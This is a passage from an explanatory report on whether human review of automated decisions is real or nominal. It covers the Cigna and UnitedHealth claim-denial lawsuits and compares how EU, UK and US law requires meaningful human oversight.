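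The patients had already received their care, so the harm was usually a bill for a few hundred dollars. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had to appeal twice over a $350 blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. On his first appeal, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no previous record of a deficiency, although his doctor had found it through this test. An outside reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test. One Cigna document predicted that only 5% of people would appeal.

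Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete", and said it had designed PxDx to speed up payment of routine claims. In a *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which sets out both sides' positions, Cigna says that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate and that its doctors approved a refusal after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, Cigna's policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim". This description doesn't mention the patient's medical records, so the two sides may disagree less about what the doctors looked at than about how long they took.

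The court has dismissed the patients' main claim for benefits and half of the original plaintiffs. It allowed claims that Cigna had breached its duty to members and violated California's unfair competition law. In October 2026, the remaining plaintiffs asked to represent 3 million members, according to *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026). The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which both sides filed in August, gives a trial date of 30 November 2027.

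### UnitedHealth and the length of a patient's stay

UnitedHealth's nH Predict estimates how long patients will need care after they leave hospital. It compares each patient with about six million others in a database. The lawsuit over nH Predict concerns people with Medicare Advantage, the private version of the US public health insurance for older people, who were recovering in nursing facilities.

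UnitedHealth's plan documents said "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide claims. The plaintiffs allege that the company used the nH Predict tool instead and overrode the doctors treating the patients. The company denies this. A spokesperson for its subsidiary Optum, quoted in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, said the tool helps staff tell families what care a patient may need and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the member's plan.

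Both could be partly true. A doctor might sign every decision but have little freedom to depart from the estimate. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an industry critic's account, says internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the days nH Predict had projected. Staff who missed it risked discipline. For a projected 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours, although the target may have applied to an average over many patients.

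The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for his care for nearly a year, until he died. The news site STAT exposed the use of nH Predict in November 2023, and the families sued that month.

The complaint also says that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. That figure is the share of appealed refusals that were reversed, and only about 0.2% of patients appealed, according to the complaint. Out of 10,000 refusals, this would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Nobody knows how many of the other 9,980 refusals were wrong, so the true error rate could in principle be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make 90% too high, but some of them may be too ill to do so.

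A US Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth, the subsidiary that built nH Predict. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites this finding. The increase is a reason for concern, but it doesn't prove that the extra refusals were wrong.

That order, from March 2026, required UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, how the company supervised it and how it evaluated its care coordinators and medical directors. UnitedHealth doesn't have to reveal the source code. The judge left open whether nH Predict decides coverage. Only the claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith have survived, and they depend largely on whether humans made the decisions, as UnitedHealth had promised.

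By August 2026 the two sides were arguing about money, with the plaintiffs claiming that members overpaid for their insurance because they didn't get those human decisions. In their *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), they also object to a new defence that the company wants to add. Under the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent other members, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

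### What the reviewers lacked

| Case | What was missing | Status of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | An officer to check the debt against real pay records | Finding of a Royal Commission |
| Dutch childcare benefits | The reason for a high score | Research by Amnesty International |
| Cigna's PxDx | Time, and the patient's file | Internal documents and former staff; Cigna disputes the time |
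| UnitedHealth's nH Predict | Authority to depart from the projected stay | Allegation, which UnitedHealth denies |

Having a doctor review the records might not have been enough. Van Terheyden's first appeal went to a doctor who considered his records and still refused to pay. A reviewer who didn't work for Cigna accepted his claim. Even when Cigna's doctors had minutes instead of seconds, they were under pressure to be quick. In a later ProPublica investigation, reposted by PNHP, a former medical director recalled colleagues complaining that they couldn't do a good job in the four minutes allowed for approving a treatment in advance.

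All four institutions stood to save or recover money when a decision went against the person concerned. Robodebt began as a budget measure. According to Amnesty International, the Dutch tax authority had an incentive to seize as much money as possible to prove its system was efficient. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared. A reviewer in such an organisation can easily see how much a refusal saves, but somebody else is harmed if the refusal is wrong.

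Better software would have solved little of this. Robodebt did its arithmetic correctly, and PxDx apparently matched claims to the list as Cigna intended. The Australian government mistakenly treated an average as proof of a debt, which was also illegal. At Cigna, people decided that a mismatch was enough to refuse payment, and the company's lawyers approved the plan. The Dutch model had the clearest software fault, but officials had chosen to include nationality, and removing it wouldn't have stopped the authority from demanding back a family's entire benefit. It is too early to say whether there was a fault at UnitedHealth or, if there was, where it lay.

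The right to appeal didn't make up for the lack of a proper review either. Recipients of Robodebt notices had to find old payslips, and Dutch parents had to guess which documents the tax office wanted. When few people appeal, an institution can reverse nearly every challenged refusal and still save money on the rest. A high rate of successful appeals should therefore have prompted institutions to check the refusals nobody challenged.

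These cases show how human review can fail, but not how often it does. They are well known because the harm was large, or because somebody leaked documents or went to court. Public inquiries don't investigate offices where reviewers correct a system's mistakes, or where they miss mistakes that nobody discovers. The 300,000 refusals at Cigna were not necessarily errors. The former executive who developed PxDx says it identified claims that Cigna had a right to refuse. To find out how often that was true, outside doctors would have to read the patients' files for a random sample of those refusals.

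## What does the law require of human oversight?

Few laws guarantee that a person will make a high-stakes decision. The EU bans some fully automated decisions but allows broad exceptions, and the UK now mostly offers human review afterwards. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them, and staff to be assigned to do so. Some American states go further and require a person to make the decision, but only in narrow areas such as denying patients treatment.

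### The EU's ban and its exceptions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples are an automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

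The text calls this a right, but in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union treated it as a ban that applies even if nobody invokes it.

The ban has three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. In each case the person must be able to give their side, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. The limits are tighter for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

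A bank that qualifies for an exception can therefore refuse a loan without anyone looking at the application, and has to involve a person only if the applicant objects. In such cases the ban becomes a right to request human review, which helps only the applicants who use it.

A bank might also try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each refusal, so that the decision is no longer "solely" automated. Anticipating this, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has warned that reviewers should not "routinely" apply a system's recommendation and must have the authority and competence to go against it.

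### When a score is already a decision

SCHUFA gives German businesses scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused a woman, known in the case as OQ, a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but said the factors and their weights were a trade secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

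SCHUFA knew how the score worked but claimed that it had not decided anything. If the CJEU had accepted that claim, OQ could not have found out how she was judged, because the lender, which had made the decision, generally wouldn't know how the score worked. The CJEU instead ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision when another organisation "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases.

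SCHUFA's scoring was therefore unlawful unless an exception applied. The EU Court of Justice let the German court decide whether a national law provided one, according to the law firm Michalsons.

The ruling matters for nominal review because the court considered how a score is used in practice, not only who signs the decision. If a bank employee refuses everyone with a low score, the employee's involvement no longer protects the company that supplied the score. But the court did not say how often a bank must follow a score to count as drawing on it "strongly". Agreement with a score is also an imperfect measure of reliance on it. In the Wisconsin bail trial, the judge's decisions often matched recommendations the judge had not seen. A bank might likewise have refused most of the same applicants without the score, so measuring the score's effect would require a comparison with decisions made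 without it.

### How Britain reversed the rule

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since replaced Article 22. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, allows most significant decisions to be fully automated as long as the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*, the ICO describes this as a change from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

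A British lender no longer needs one of the three exceptions before it lets software refuse a loan. Medicine has changed less, because the Act still bans fully automated significant decisions that use sensitive data, including health data, unless there is explicit consent, or a contract or law combined with a substantial public interest. A hospital that wanted software to clear mammograms without human review would have to meet one of these conditions.

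The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". This should prevent an organisation from escaping the rules with a token signature, but much depends on how "meaningful" is interpreted. When judging whether involvement is meaningful, organisations must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. Ministers can make regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, specifying cases that do or do not count as meaningful involvement. A future government could use this power to strengthen or weaken the test.

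The regulator's draft guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), says the reviewer should consider the relevant data, understand the system's limits and have the discretion to change the result. They must also act before the decision takes effect. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count as involvement in its decisions. The organisation should keep a record of what the reviewer did.

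Spot checks are not enough either, because the cases nobody checks have no human involvement. If a benefits office, for example, sends only uncertain claims to caseworkers and lets software decide the rest, those other claims are fully automated decisions and need the legal safeguards. But if it makes caseworkers approve every claim to avoid this, they may have so little attention for each one that they catch fewer errors.

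The ICO's consultation on the draft closed on 29 May 2026 (ICO, 2026), and the final version will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

The same Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process includes no opportunity for a person to accept, reject or influence them. Apparently, a decision would not count as entirely automated if an officer could have objected to it, even if the officer never read the file.

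### What the AI Act requires of overseers

The GDPR applies to particular decisions about people, whereas the oversight rules in the EU's AI Act cover how companies build high-risk systems and how organisations use them. A hospital or employer could comply with the Act by having a person approve each decision (a human in the loop) or monitor the system and intervene when needed (a human on the loop), depending on the risks and how independently the system works.

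Article 14 makes the company that provides the system responsible for designing it so that people can oversee it effectively. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results;
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much;
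- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure.

This covers most of what Sterz and colleagues mean by power and knowledge, but does not directly address having enough time or wanting to reduce the risk.

Unusually, the law names automation bias, but it requires only that providers enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. Awareness may not help much, because a radiologist who knows that software can mislead still has to work out which of its suggestions are wrong. A provider might meet this requirement with a warning in the manual, even if the screen design encouraged people to accept every suggestion.

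Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. If each checker confirmed one false match in five, two who judged independently would both confirm only one in 25. But if the second knew that a colleague had approved the match and usually agreed, they could both confirm close to one in five.

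EU or national lawmakers can waive this two-person check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. These are among the settings where a false match could do the most harm.

### What employers, hospitals and agencies must do

Under the AI Act, an organisation that uses an AI system is its deployer. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the necessary support. A reviewer with 15 seconds per case could argue that this support includes time, although the article doesn't mention time. Deployers are otherwise free to organise their own staff and resources.

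They must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think it poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must stop using it and notify the provider and the authorities. They must keep the automatically generated logs they control, in most cases for at least six months. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace, and organisations that use certain high-risk systems to make or assist decisions about people must tell those people.

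Police searching for a suspect in recorded images also may not rely on a biometric match alone to make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone. This rule goes beyond requiring a system that people could oversee, but an officer might still find weak supporting evidence convincing because the software has already identified a suspect.

These duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in amendments known as the AI Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* links the delay to late technical standards and a need for more guidance.

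| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Systems used in areas such as employment, education, policing, essential services and justice | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems that are regulated products, or safety components of them | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Medical devices are among the regulated products, so many diagnostic tools fall under the later date. Hospitals still have to follow medical device and data protection law in the meantime.

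The Omnibus also weakened a general duty to make sure staff understand AI. Organisations now have to "support the development" of this knowledge but don't have to guarantee any individual's level of knowledge. Article 26 will still require competent overseers for high-risk systems. Separate proposals to change the GDPR were still under negotiation when the Omnibus took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

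### American laws that reserve a decision for a person

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from using AI or other software to refuse, delay or change care on the grounds that it isn't medically necessary. Only a doctor or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may make that decision, and they must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances.

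The law therefore specifies both who must decide and what the reviewer must look at. It also covers refusals after treatment, so a Californian insurer would probably break it if its doctors refused such claims without considering patients' histories, as Cigna's doctors allegedly did. The state can inspect the software. But SB 1120 sets no minimum time for a review, and a doctor could open a file without reading it.

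Other states have similar rules. In 2025, Texas prohibited insurers' reviewers from using automated systems to make adverse decisions. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each refusal based on medical necessity individually and exercise independent judgement. State laws generally don't apply to coverage decisions by Medicare Advantage plans, such as those in the UnitedHealth case. Federal rules in force since 2024 require these plans to consider each patient's circumstances and have a professional with relevant expertise review refusals.

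Illinois went further for therapy in August 2025. Its law prohibits companies from offering AI as a therapist and licensed therapists from letting AI make therapeutic decisions or talk to clients as a therapist would. A therapist may use AI to draft a treatment plan but must review and approve it. An investigator can easily check the ban on AI conversations by seeing who is talking to the client, but would find it much harder to tell whether the therapist thought about a plan before approving it.

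In September 2026, California also adopted a law against firing decisions made by AI alone. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill on automated management, the No Robo Bosses Act, in October 2025. A rule against "AI-only" decisions raises the same difficulty as the word "solely" in Article 22, since an employer can add a manager who approves whatever the AI decides.

California's privacy regulations are closer to a general right to a human, which most Americans in the Johns Hopkins survey wanted. From January 2027, businesses covered by the regulations must let people opt out of automated decisions about matters such as loans, housing, jobs and healthcare. Some exceptions apply, including for businesses that offer an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. The regulations treat a decision as automated unless a person who knows how to interpret the output analyses it alongside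 other relevant information and has the authority to change the result.

### Where regulators let AI act without a clinician

Regulators have also approved systems that make a medical decision alone. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes. Without needing a clinician to interpret the photographs, the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another screening in 12 months.

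In a trial with 900 patients at ten primary care sites, the software correctly identified 87.4% of those with more than mild disease and 89.5% of those without it. If 100 of 1,000 patients had the disease, the software would refer about 87 of them, miss 13, and refer about 95 other patients unnecessarily.

The authorisation limits the harm from these errors. It covers adults with diabetes who have not been diagnosed with retinopathy, and excludes people with certain eye symptoms or previous eye treatment. Patients with a positive result see a specialist, who can correct a false alarm, but a missed case is not checked until the next screening. That may be acceptable where patients would otherwise have no eye examination, but it would be harder to defend if the software replaced an available specialist who missed fewer cases.

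Utah went further in January 2026, when it announced a pilot that lets an AI system from Doctronic renew prescriptions. The system asks patients about their health and can renew about 190 common medicines that a clinician has already prescribed. The pilot excludes controlled drugs and injections, and the system has to pass uncertain cases to a doctor. Doctors had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system could act alone in that class.

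This review produces evidence before doctors stop reviewing each renewal, and most oversight rules don't require such evidence. But even if doctors found no harmful renewals among the 250 cases, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2%. Doctors might also miss some errors, so the safety of later patients depends partly on how carefully the doctors check and on what Utah monitors afterwards.

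### Which rules could detect a nominal review?

A regulator can easily check that a reviewer exists and has permission to override the system. To find out whether the review is effective, it needs records of what the reviewer saw, how long they took and what they changed, as well as some way to check whether the reviewer was right.

| Rule | What it requires | What could expose a nominal review |
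|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, after SCHUFA | No fully automated significant decision without an exception | Evidence that a score almost always settles the outcome |
| UK rule for most organisations | Safeguards when no person was meaningfully involved | Records of each reviewer's involvement, under the draft guidance |
| UK rule for intelligence services | An opportunity for a person to influence the decision | Nothing in the test itself |
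| AI Act Articles 14 and 26 | A system that people can oversee, and competent overseers | Logs, if they record what overseers do |
| California's SB 1120 | A professional who considers the patient's history | Records showing which files the professional opened |

The British draft guidance and SB 1120 are the most useful against the kind of review alleged at Cigna, because both concern what the reviewer does with an individual case. An average of 1.2 seconds per case would be strong evidence that nobody had considered the facts. But under either the guidance or SB 1120, it would be hard to detect a reviewer who spends three minutes on every file and still follows the AI's wrong suggestions, as most of the radiologists in Dratsch's study did.

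Guidance from ADGM, the Abu Dhabi Global Market financial centre, recommends monitoring how often and why reviewers accept or reject an AI system's output, and flagging those who routinely agree. This monitoring costs little and would show where to investigate. But agreement alone doesn't prove that a review is only a formality, and a company that sets a target for overrides might push staff to overturn correct outputs.

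Green's objection to assuming that oversight works applies to all the rules in the table. None sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch or requires an organisation to show that adding a reviewer reduces mistakes. A regulator could get much of this evidence by requiring organisations to test reviewers with planted errors and report the results.
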